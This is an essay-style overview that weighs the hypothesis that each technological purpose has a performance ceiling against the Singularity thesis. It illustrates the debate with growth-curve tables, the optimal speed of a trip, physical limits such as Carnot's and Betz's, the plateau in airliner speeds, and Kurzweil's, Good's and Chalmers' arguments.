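# The technological maximum: whether technical progress has a ceiling for each purpose

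## What the hypothesis says and what it opposes

The technological maximum hypothesis defines a technology as a set of designs fitted to a purpose (the job the technology is for) under constraints such as physical law, materials, price, safety and users' needs. According to the hypothesis, the constraints set a best possible performance for each purpose, called the technological maximum, and progress slows as designs approach it. According to the opposing Singularity thesis, technical progress drives further progress, usually through artificial intelligence, and will become so fast that ordinary forecasting will no longer be possible.

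A soup spoon is a simple example. Its purpose is to carry liquid food to the mouth. The bowl has to fit the mouth, the handle has to fit the hand, and the spoon has to be cheap, washable and hard to break. Steel has largely replaced wood and silver, and factories make spoons for pennies, but a diner from ancient Rome would recognise a modern spoon and know how to use it. Engineers with an unlimited budget could make a spoon lighter or prettier, but they could hardly make one ten times better at moving soup.

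The existence of a maximum does not show that progress slows on the way there. Performance could in principle improve at full speed until it reached the maximum. The claim that progress slows because each improvement is harder to find than the last needs separate evidence.

### A design, a purpose, or all technology

A ceiling is a level that a measure of performance approaches but does not pass. Arguments about the limits of technology often confuse ceilings on a design, a purpose and technology as a whole. Lighting illustrates the differences well.

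A ceiling on a design limits only that design. An incandescent lamp makes light by heating a wire, which gives off most of its energy as heat however the lamp is made, but fluorescent tubes and then LED lamps make light by other means and are much more efficient. A ceiling on a purpose limits every design that serves it. No lamp, including any not yet invented, can give out more energy as visible light than it draws from the socket. A ceiling on technology as a whole would be a point after which nobody could do any job markedly better than before and no new jobs worth doing turned up.

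The hypothesis is that technical progress has a ceiling for each purpose. Its opponents also accept that each design has a ceiling. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth only until it "exhausts its potential", when a different method takes over. Even if every purpose has a ceiling, technology as a whole may not, because people can take up new purposes. In 1800, for example, nobody was trying to send a voice across an ocean. The hypothesis implies an end to progress in general only if one also assumes that the purposes worth serving will run out, or that new ones will matter less and less.

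*The limits of technological potential*, a short essay by Polansky that comes closer than most to stating the hypothesis, slides between different kinds of ceiling. Polansky writes that technology "appears, develops, reaches maturity and stabilizes", and most of the essay's examples are about purposes. The flight from London to New York is no longer getting shorter, cars no longer get faster in ordinary use, and a better refrigerator is a small advance compared with having one at all. But Polansky also cites the slowdown of single-core computing as evidence against an AI takeoff. That is a ceiling on one processor design, and chip makers responded by putting many cores side by side. The essay's list of physical limits also includes the speed of light, which limits every technology. These claims can all be true, but evidence for one kind of ceiling does little to support another. The examples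 are also hand-picked and come without measurements.

Constraints other than physics can also set the ceiling for a purpose. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound, and airlines gave it up more because of fuel, fares and noise than because of any law of nature. As Polansky points out, most countries limit the speed of cars by law, and safety limits it in practice where the law does not. Such a maximum changes when the constraint changes. This may make the hypothesis too easy to defend, because if a stalled technology starts to improve again, a defender can always answer that the constraints changed.

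Polansky complains that nobody can refute the Singularity thesis by observation unless its supporters attach a date. The same complaint applies to the hypothesis of a technological maximum. The claim that there is a ceiling somewhere is compatible with any amount of progress, so the hypothesis can be tested only if someone names the purpose, holds the constraints fixed, and gives a level for the ceiling or at least a time by which progress should have slowed.

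### Three curves that begin alike

Part of the dispute is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, like money at a fixed rate of compound interest. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the standard example of an S-curve, starts almost exponentially, but the percentage falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

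Three hypothetical technologies start with a performance of 1 and at first improve by 10% a year, compounded continuously. One grows logistically towards a ceiling of 1,000, and another grows hyperbolically, following a formula that reaches infinity in year 100.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
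| 20 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 52 | 55 | 165 |
| 60 | 288 | 403 | 9,537 |
| 80 | 749 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 957 | 22,026 | no finite value |

For the first ten years the three columns stay within 6% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 60 the hyperbolic figure is more than thirty times the logistic one. The height of the ceiling also has little effect on the early numbers. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would change the logistic figure for year 10 by less than 0.2%, which is one reason it is so hard to forecast a ceiling from early data.

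The two sides therefore expect different things from the same run of rapid growth. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip to last. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, reports that in a 2005 interview he attributed this to "the nature of exponentials". It also cites world population and oil production as cases of explosive growth that later slowed. Such cases show that growth can look exponential for a long time and then slow, but not that any particular run of growth is about to slow.

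A hyperbolic growth curve rises to infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do this, so a process that has followed such a curve must change before that date. Growth may then level off, but the formula can't be used to predict whether it will.

### How "singularity" became a word about technology

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero and its value grows without limit. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, his friend for 25 years. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to him to be leading towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar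 form. This is one sentence in a long memoir, and it is Ulam's summary of the conversation rather than a record of von Neumann's words. It gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and had earlier guessed 1978, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy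 (2016).

The dates were wrong, but that does not refute the argument. A ceiling matters to it because an explosion requires machines to have much room left for improvement and each improvement to come more easily than the last. Good's definition guarantees only that the machine is a better designer than any human being.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with the word "singularity" from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, briefly in a 1983 magazine article and then at length ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. That intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before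 2005 or after 2030. He called the change a singularity because people would have to discard their existing models of the world once they reached it. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

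Kurzweil (2005) moved the emphasis from a single event to a trend. *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future period, which he dates to 2045, when technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of tools helps to make the next, so progress speeds up. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

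Kurzweil quotes the sentence from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as von Neumann's own, leaves out the words about changes in how people live, and takes it to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam mentioned acceleration but did not specify its form. In Kurzweil's own version, growth rates become so large that the change would look like a rupture to present-day people, but they stay finite, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense either. Kurzweil also describes a ceiling. He expects the acceleration to continue until intelligence comes close to "saturating" the nearby matter and energy, by which he means using them for computation as well as physics permits. After that, intelligence can only spread outward.

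The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected that all this is extrapolation. He argued that chip engineers never denied that Moore's law would meet physical limits, while believers in the Singularity extend it indefinitely and apply the same curve to biotechnology and the study of the mind. The first part of this criticism does not apply to Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth in a series of computing methods, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he extrapolates that series. But Nordmann's objection also applies to the series, since four successful transitions between methods do not guarantee a fifth.

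### The ceiling under other names

The ceiling hypothesis has no known founding text. "Technological maximum" is a description rather than an established term, and writers who hold this idea or a similar one use other names.

Vinge, a leading advocate of the Singularity, also described how progress could end. He wrote that if nobody managed to build superhuman intelligence, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. This would bring a golden age, but also "an end of progress". Vinge noted that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had already predicted such a future, and that Stent too had named transhuman intelligence as something that would overturn the prediction.

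Engineers call a technology mature when its early faults are gone and its improvements have become small. Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient, and gives energy efficiency as the obvious example. This claim is almost the same as the hypothesis, because a machine that already turns most of its fuel into useful work cannot become ten times more efficient.

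Willems (2025), in *Beyond the Plateau*, also expects a slowdown, but largely because projects are becoming so large and complex that private investors may stop paying for them. Such a slowdown can look like a ceiling on a graph even when performance is still far below the best possible. Willems also doubts that new discoveries will always improve anything in practice. For example, engineers already build systems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is true, so Willems expects a proof to leave most technology unchanged.

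Writers interpret the same history in four ways. Some expect every purpose to have a ceiling and progress to slow as designs approach it. Supporters of the Singularity thesis expect self-reinforcing research to carry progress past any limit that matters in practice. Others accept that a ceiling exists but think it is so far above present technology that progress could accelerate enormously before reaching it. Still others think new designs and new purposes allow progress to continue even as old ones reach their limits. These groups disagree about whether measured technologies level off, whether anyone can forecast a ceiling before reaching it, whether ceilings on single purposes limit the whole economy, and whether automated research would raise ceilings or only reach them sooner.

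## The case for a ceiling and what it predicts

The case for a ceiling treats design as constrained optimisation, which means looking for the best option among those that the constraints allow. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers look for the design that does a job at the lowest cost, or that does it best for a given cost.
2. Physical law, materials, prices, safety rules and users' needs rule out some designs and limit how well the rest can perform.
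3. Each job therefore has a best achievable performance under those constraints.
4. As designs get closer to it, each further improvement is smaller or takes more work to find.
5. Progress on the job therefore slows, unless a constraint changes.

Few people would dispute the first three steps, which don't establish how high the maximum is. The argument depends mostly on the claim that improvements get smaller near the maximum.

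### The cheapest speed for a trip

A trip of fixed length shows how the best design depends on its constraints. A faster vehicle spends fewer hours on the way, so crew wages and other costs of time fall. If v is the speed, the cost of time is a/v, where a depends on the length of the trip and the value of an hour. But speed also costs fuel. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, as Slate explained in an article on why airliners have not become faster. The fuel bill for the trip is therefore about bv², where b depends on the price of fuel and on the vehicle's shape and engine. The total is

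cost = a/v + bv²

The cost is lowest at the speed where going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it added in fuel. Setting the slope of the cost curve, −a/v² + 2bv, to zero gives

best speed = (a/2b)^(1/3)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the best speed is 1, and other speeds compare with it as follows.

| Speed | Cost of time | Cost of fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
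| 0.75 | 2.67 | 0.56 | 3.23 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.16 |
| 1.50 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 3.58 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Speeding up from 0.50 to 0.75 saves 1.02. The same increase again saves only 0.23, and the next one makes the trip dearer.

If engineers find a shape that halves b, the best speed rises by only 26%, because it varies with the cube root of 1/b, and the total cost falls by 21%. To raise the best speed tenfold, they would have to cut b to a thousandth of its old value. The best speed also changes with the economy. It falls by 21% if fuel doubles in price and rises by 26% if travellers' time doubles in value.

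This formula has diminishing returns but no ceiling. If b could keep falling, the best speed would keep rising, though much more slowly than b fell. A ceiling appears only if something, such as the need to push air out of the way, stops b from falling further.

The reasoning goes back to 1950, when the engineers Gabrielli and von Kármán compared ships, trains, cars and aircraft in their paper "What Price Speed?". According to Ingenia's *What Price Speed*, a follow-up by four railway researchers at Imperial College London, any form of transport balances the cost of moving people or goods against the value of the time they lose on the way.

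### Why improvements shrink

In *The Promise of Design Evolution*, an essay for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the engineer Adrian Bejan argues that diminishing returns appear in every mature design. One of his examples is a cantilever, a beam that sticks out from a wall and carries a load at its free end. Tapering a solid rod reduces the material needed to carry the same load to a third, hollowing it out reduces it to half, and doing both reduces it to a sixth. Tapering the rod first saves two thirds of the original material, and hollowing it out afterwards saves only another sixth.

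The beam example supports the argument less well than it seems to. Hollowing the beam halves its material whether engineers do it before or after tapering. Doing it second saves fewer kilograms but the same percentage, and growth rates are percentages. If engineers kept finding tricks that each halved the beam's weight, progress would be exponential. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the tricks become weaker or rarer.

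Bejan gives the example of a steam power station, which engineers make more efficient by using some steam from the turbine to warm the water before it enters the boiler. One feedwater heater raises efficiency by 9%, while an infinite number would raise it by 20.7%. The first heater therefore provides more than two fifths of the method's maximum gain. Each later heater reduces the same waste, which comes from heating cold water directly with a very hot fire, so each has less waste left to reduce.

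Searching for designs gives another reason. Suppose engineers test designs at random and the possible scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After n tests, the best score is on average n/(n+1), which is 0.91 after ten tests, 0.990 after a hundred and 0.999 after a thousand. Multiplying the number of tests by ten adds 0.08 the first time and only 0.009 the next.

In this model, the chance that the nth test beats all earlier ones is 1/n, so new records become rare. But the same is true if scores have no upper limit, so rarer records do not prove that there is a ceiling. Real engineers also learn from their failures instead of testing at random. Supporters of the Singularity thesis expect machines to run far more tests than people can and to learn more from each. In the model, faster testing brings the best score close to 1 sooner but cannot raise it above 1.

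Bejan goes further and concludes that the efficiency of the best power stations must level off over time because it has a physical limit. That conclusion needs both the limit and a reason for gains to shrink, such as the one that applies to the heaters.

### Where ceilings come from

Physical laws set the firmest ceilings, and engineers can often calculate them before building anything. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, turns heat into work by letting it flow from something hot to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit how much of the heat any such engine can convert. The limit is now written as 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with both temperatures in kelvin. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 20°C, it is about 66%. Hotter steam would raise the limit, so in practice the ceiling also depends on how high a temperature the available metals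 can withstand.

A wind turbine can capture at most 59.3% of the wind's energy, a limit named after the German physicist Albert Betz. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it down, but if it stopped the air completely, that air would block any more from passing through the blades. If x is the wind's speed after the turbine divided by its speed before, the turbine captures ½(1 + x)(1 − x²) of the energy. This share is highest when x is one third, where it equals 16/27, or about 59.3%. The limit applies to one kind of design, a rotor in the open wind, and not to the purpose of generating electricity.

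Other ceilings come from trade-offs between goals. Car makers have tried to make cars lighter to save fuel, but as Ingenia notes, air conditioning, heating and air bags have added weight. Physics would allow a much lighter car, but most buyers would not want it, and safety regulators might not allow it on the road.

A ceiling can also appear because people have all they need. Human hearing stops near 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. A digital recording can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, which is the number of times it measures the sound each second. A rate slightly above 40 kHz therefore captures every frequency a listener can hear, and compact discs use 44.1 kHz. Engineers could easily sample ten times faster, but no listener would hear the difference. Some studios record at higher rates for a different purpose, which is to help with editing.

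Some of these ceilings are more permanent than others. No invention will let an open rotor exceed Betz's limit. A ceiling set by a trade-off shifts whenever prices, laws or materials change, and one set by a satisfied need lasts only until people want something else.

### Airliners since 1958

The speed of travel between continents rose for half a century and then levelled off. In *Moore’s Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, puts the average rise at 5.6% a year between 1900, when large ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h, and 1958, when the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h. The speed has hardly changed since, and Smil puts the Boeing 787 only a few per cent above the 707. Had the earlier trend continued, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 36,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

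MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009) gives the 707's specified cruising speed as 525 knots (972 km/h) and that of later airliners as 480 to 510 knots, which would make them 3% to 9% slower. The two accounts differ on the speed of the 707, probably because an aircraft's cruising speed depends on how much fuel its operator is willing to burn. Either way, the change in half a century is less than 10%. The aviation consultancy Landrum & Brown (2025) reports that most commercial jets have cruised at around Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound) for the past four decades. Modern engines and airframes are generally most efficient near that speed.

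Mark Drela, the aeronautics professor who answered the question for MIT, says the main reason is fuel economy. Newer engines have front fans nearly 10 feet across and send up to 93% of the air around the turbine instead of through it. They get the same thrust by moving more air more slowly, which saves fuel but works best at somewhat lower speeds. Slower aircraft also need less wing sweep, which makes them smaller, lighter and cheaper. Engineers used better engines to reduce the cost of flying, although they could have used them to increase speed.

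Airlines make the same calculation as in the trip example. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007), a guide for Boeing's customers, explains that each airline enters a "cost index" into the flight computer, which uses it to choose the speed. The index is the hourly cost of flying time divided by the price of fuel. For a typical Boeing 757 flight, an index of zero, which ignores the cost of time, gives a cruising speed of Mach 0.778. The highest setting, which ignores the cost of fuel, gives Mach 0.847. An index of 70 gives Mach 0.794.

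The range from the most fuel-efficient speed to the fastest is therefore only 9%, much narrower than the simple formula implies. *The Jet Fuel Shock* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that jet fuel prices rose by 121% in the year to April 2026. In the formula, such a rise would lower the best speed by 23%, but a 757 with an index of 70 could slow down by only 2% to save fuel. The formula leaves out the extra drag a wing creates when holding up an aircraft at low speed and the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. These effects confine airliners to a narrow band of speeds, which helps to explain why cruising speed has stayed so steady despite large changes in fuel prices.

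Concorde flew at speeds beyond that steep rise in drag. Britain and France developed it under a treaty, and it stayed in service from 1976 until 2003. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, the loud noise people on the ground hear as the aircraft passes. Drela called the boom "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners.

Newer designs face the same constraints. *Environmental Limits on Supersonic Aircraft in 2035* (2022), from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that the supersonic aircraft it studied would burn seven to nine times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as subsonic ones. It also estimated that limits on noise and climate impact would shrink their potential market in 2035 by 95% to 100%. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, gives a lower figure, but still expects supersonic aircraft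 to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide as subsonic ones for each kilometre a paying passenger travels.

The manufacturer Boom Supersonic disagrees. Its *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* blames the stagnation on history and policy. In this account, governments and manufacturers built large supersonic aircraft before they had the technology to make them efficient. The ban on flying them over land then ruined the business case, and the big manufacturers turned to small gains in efficiency. Boom argues that carbon fibre, modern aerodynamics and better engines would now make a supersonic airliner profitable at business-class fares.

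Boom has a commercial interest in its explanation, but that explanation fits the history almost as well as Drela's. Both sides agree that a plateau exists and that physics allows faster flight, but they disagree about whether the ban or the cost of fuel matters more. If countries lift their bans, the market will test the two explanations. An American executive order of June 2025 directed the aviation regulator to repeal the ban in the United States. If supersonic airliners then took over the long routes at ordinary fares, that would show that the law was largely responsible for the plateau since 1958. A small service for business travellers would be much weaker evidence, since Concorde already offered one.

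### How much room is left

When a technology has a known limit, the largest factor by which it can improve is the limit divided by the present value. An electric motor that turns 95% of its electricity into motion can improve by a factor of at most 100/95, or about 5%. Vinding uses this reasoning to argue against forecasts of explosive growth. He puts the efficiency of electric pumps and motors at around 90%, which leaves room for an 11% improvement, and that of the best solar panels at above 40%, which leaves room for a factor of less than 2.5. He concludes that many technologies "can at most be marginally improved". That describes motors well, but a solar panel that produced twice as much electricity from the same sunlight would be more than a marginal improvement.

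The rule can also support the opposite conclusion. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites futures researcher Anders Sandberg's view that most technologies are far from their fundamental limits. Rock-crushing machines are only about 1% efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while present ones deliver about four.

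These figures show that Vinding's motors are not typical, but they probably overstate the room for improvement. The limit of about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity assumes that a heat pump delivers its heat at room temperature, but a real one has to heat its radiators well above that. With radiators at 45°C and outside air at 10°C, the limit falls to about nine, so a pump that delivers four can improve by a factor of little more than two. Other practical constraints lower the maximum further, so the physical limit gives only an upper bound on the room for improvement.

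The answer also depends on what one measures. Raising a motor's efficiency from 95% to 97.5% gives less than 3% more mechanical output but halves the waste heat, which matters a great deal if cooling is the problem. The motor can also become lighter, quieter or cheaper, and none of these measures has a known limit as clear as 100% efficiency.

### Whether the slowdown has already begun

Some writers argue that technology is already visibly slowing down. Nordmann, who also objects to extrapolating Moore's law, denies that progress has been accelerating at all. Born in 1956, he compares his life with his grandmother's, which lasted from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. He has mainly seen the rise of information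 technology and the contraceptive pill, and thinks inventions have made far less difference in his lifetime.

Lists like this depend on what the writer chooses to include. The figure for child mortality is better evidence, but mortality cannot fall below zero. After a fall of 80%, preventing every remaining child death would save only a quarter as many lives per birth as the earlier fall did, so later generations could not match the grandmother's gains. This supports the idea of a ceiling for preventing child deaths, but it does not show that people became worse at inventing things.

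Nordmann's other example is the link between brains and computers. In 2002 users could send two bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts predicted that by 2020 such links would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the critical limit, the great concentration a user needs to send each bit. Research teams have since built implants that turn attempted speech into text at more than 60 words a minute. That is still slower than ordinary conversation, so the forecast was too optimistic, but the limit Nordmann named applied only to the designs of his day, not to the purpose they served.

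The Foresight Institute, which promotes research into nanotechnology, opposes Nordmann but concedes much of his case in its reply, *What Singularity?*. The reply accepts what he writes about the effects of technology on the average person. On this view, middle-class families in the 1950s were essentially as comfortable as later ones, and basic living conditions in rich countries had reached a "good enough" point. This describes a ceiling that comes from satisfied needs.

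The reply, however, argues that progress slowed where consumers could see the results, because visible technologies and frightening ones such as nuclear power are the easiest to oppose. Computing, which met little opposition, kept advancing quickly, and so did basic science. Meanwhile, unused knowledge built up, so a more daring culture, perhaps in China, could produce "huge apparent advances" almost overnight. The next day's post, Foresight Institute's *ESP*, sums this up by saying that people's changing needs had distorted progress rather than slowed it.

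Opposition explains some cases, including part of the history of nuclear power and supersonic flight, but it does not explain why refrigerators and electric motors improve slowly, since hardly anyone campaigns against them. If opposition caused the slowdown, countries with little of it should pull far ahead in everyday technology. A ceiling is the better explanation if their trains, kitchens and aircraft end up much like everyone else's.

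Willems makes a broader claim than Nordmann. Based on what people know today, he considers a plateau inevitable, and he places the burden of proof on anyone who expects new physics to remove it. He argues that several technologies have already reached the flat part of their S-curves, including data-centre cooling, solar panels, rocket thrust and transistor density. He also describes rising costs in areas such as transistors and particle colliders. Transistors used to get cheaper as they got smaller, but the cost of each one is now rising. Physicists could probably build a particle collider 100 km long, but almost certainly not one of 10,000 km, and even that would be far too small to detect a graviton, the particle that may carry gravity.

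Willems also guesses which inventions will come before the plateau. He thinks good augmented-reality glasses very likely will, and treatments for a broad range of autoimmune diseases probably will. He doubts anyone will build a space elevator from the Earth, and considers interstellar travel unlikely. Few other defenders of a ceiling make guesses that could turn out wrong, although his have no dates. His examples are uneven, because physicists can calculate a solar panel's limit, whereas the cost of a transistor depends on factories, demand and manufacturing methods, all of which can change.

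### What a ceiling predicts

Whether such examples can test the Singularity thesis depends on which version of it is meant. *Rebooting the singularity*, which introduces a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, describes a period of rapid progress that begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The plateau in airliner speeds from 1958 onwards is no evidence against that version, but it does count against the broader claim that technology in general has been accelerating all along. The bounded view leads to five predictions, some of which distinguish it from the Singularity thesis better than others.

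If a ceiling causes a slowdown, progress should level off near a limit that engineers can calculate independently. Supporters of the Singularity thesis expect a new design to take over soon enough for performance to keep improving at the same rate or faster. The bounded view would be weakened if performance kept rising by a steady percentage until it was very close to the limit. It would also be weakened if progress usually stalled far below any known limit, since something other than a ceiling would then have to explain the slowdown.

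Progress in the fuel efficiency of jet aircraft may have stalled at times for reasons other than a ceiling. ICCT's *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2025) gives an average fall in fuel use of 1.3% a year from 1960 to 2019, so new aircraft in 2019 burned a little less than half as much fuel as those of 1960. ICCT's *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2020) reports that the fall averaged 2.8% a year in the 1980s and less than 1% a year over the next two decades, then sped up again in the 2010s as manufacturers introduced several new models. A steady approach to a ceiling would not produce such a revival.

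ICCT attributes the more recent plateau mainly to a lack of new models. Regulators certified six new aircraft types a year at the peak in the late 1990s and fewer than one a year after 2020. New types have typically burned about 15% less fuel than the ones they replaced. That is a large saving for an airline, which weakens one possible defense of the ceiling, that manufacturers launch fewer models because each one now offers too little.

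The limit also has to be calculated, not taken from past records. Gabrielli and von Kármán drew a line through the most efficient vehicles of 1950 to show the least power a vehicle of a given weight needed at each speed. By the time Ingenia published its update 55 years later, the best ships, land vehicles and aircraft all needed less power than the line indicated. The same update called the all-electric car "still not feasible" because batteries were too bulky, but carmakers now sell millions of them.

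Another prediction is that rival makers who face the same constraints will arrive at similar designs, as Airbus and Boeing have done with their twin-engined jets. Bejan's essay for ASME gives everyday examples, such as forks with three or four tines and cars with two axles. If the Singularity thesis is right, such similarity should be brief, because faster research will keep producing designs that make the old ones obsolete. A new design that beat a settled one by a wide margin under the same constraints would count against the bounded view. Similarity on its own is only weak evidence for that view, because companies copy one another, and regulations and existing factories favour familiar designs. An industry can therefore settle on a design well short of the best.

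Makers should also shift their effort to cost, comfort and other secondary goals once the main measure stops improving. Aviation fits this prediction well. Landrum & Brown list larger capacity, fuel efficiency, less noise and longer range as the aims of research on commercial jets, but not speed. The effort has shifted again where the easy fuel savings have run out. Manzoni and Morin (2026), in *Unraveling the Complexity in Small Fuel Efficiency Gains*, report that airlines could once save fuel by buying a solution, such as winglets (upturned wing tips that reduce drag), or by taking paper out of the cabin. The remaining savings are harder to find and take constant work to keep. Fox (2026), in *Data Will Help Airlines Save the Next Gallon of Jet Fuel*, expects further savings to come increasingly from better decisions in daily operations.

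Supporters of the Singularity thesis would expect the main measure to start rising again once research became cheap enough. The prediction of a ceiling would fail if makers kept putting most of their effort into the main measure and kept getting large gains. It is easy to get a misleading result by changing the purpose. For example, the speed at which jets cross an ocean has levelled off, but the cost of crossing by jet kept falling for decades.

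Different conditions should produce different best designs. Roberson describes an airline that was flying its aircraft faster than was economical. Boeing's method gave a best cost index of 12 for the airline's 737s and 22 for its MD-80s, an older type. Flying at these values would add one to three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and save the airline $4 million to $5 million a year. In Japan and Western Europe, but not everywhere, high-speed trains compete successfully with aircraft on journeys of up to three or four hours.

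The Singularity thesis has no clear implication about such local differences, except perhaps that they should matter less if one very capable technology became the cheapest option almost everywhere. It would count against the bounded view if the best design stayed the same however much prices and needs varied, and no physical limit explained why. Airliner speed varies very little from place to place, but this doesn't count against the view because the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound explains it.

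The last prediction is that improving one part of a system will improve the whole by less. Suppose a journey takes ten hours door to door, six of them in the air. An aircraft twice as fast would cut the total to seven hours, a saving of 30%, and even an instantaneous flight would leave four hours on the ground. In practice, the other parts can get worse. Quartz's *Why does it still take six hours to fly across the US?* reports that the trip takes longer than it did at the start of the jet age, because of longer gate times, congested airports and slower flying to save fuel. In Nordmann's medical example, a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can use, and better diagnosis depends on advances in biology that the chip does not provide.

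Supporters of the Singularity thesis answer that sufficiently capable AI would improve the slow parts too, so no bottleneck would last long. The bounded view would be wrong on this point if improving a single part regularly improved the whole by as much or more. That can happen when a better part lets people redesign everything around it. The jet engine may have been such a case, since it replaced a voyage of several days with a flight of a few hours and created a mass market that ocean liners had never had. Faster aircraft would not have that effect at an airport that kept its queues and changed nothing else.

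## The Singularity thesis in its strongest form

The Singularity thesis depends on a feedback loop in which progress speeds up further progress. Kurzweil stresses better tools and growing investment, while Good and the philosopher David Chalmers stress machines that design better machines.

### Better tools and better designers

Kurzweil derives his law of accelerating returns from evolution, which he takes to include technology as well as living things. He argues that better tools alone make progress exponential. He adds that people invest more in a method as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

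Kurzweil's main evidence is the computing speed that a dollar buys. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains the pattern with a small model in which computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows by a fixed percentage each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the percentage rise, he adds spending on computers, which he assumes also grows exponentially.

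So the feedback in this model gives only steady growth. The acceleration comes from spending, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. The model also leaves out diminishing returns, since doubling knowledge always doubles computing power. The curve Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century gives about 10⁵⁸ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2100, but physics allows a one-kilogram computer at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If $1,000 bought a one-kilogram computer, his formula would reach the limit around 2090, although he expected physical limits to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

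Good argued that if each machine designs a better one, the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This argument doesn't depend on any trend. In the abstract of his paper, Good added that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he declined to guess on what principles. His argument therefore doesn't specify how large the improvements would be. Each machine could be better than its designer while the series approached a ceiling.

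Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close this gap. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. This step depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 steps.

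Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, but the series would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. These shrinking gains would create a ceiling, even if physics allowed far more.

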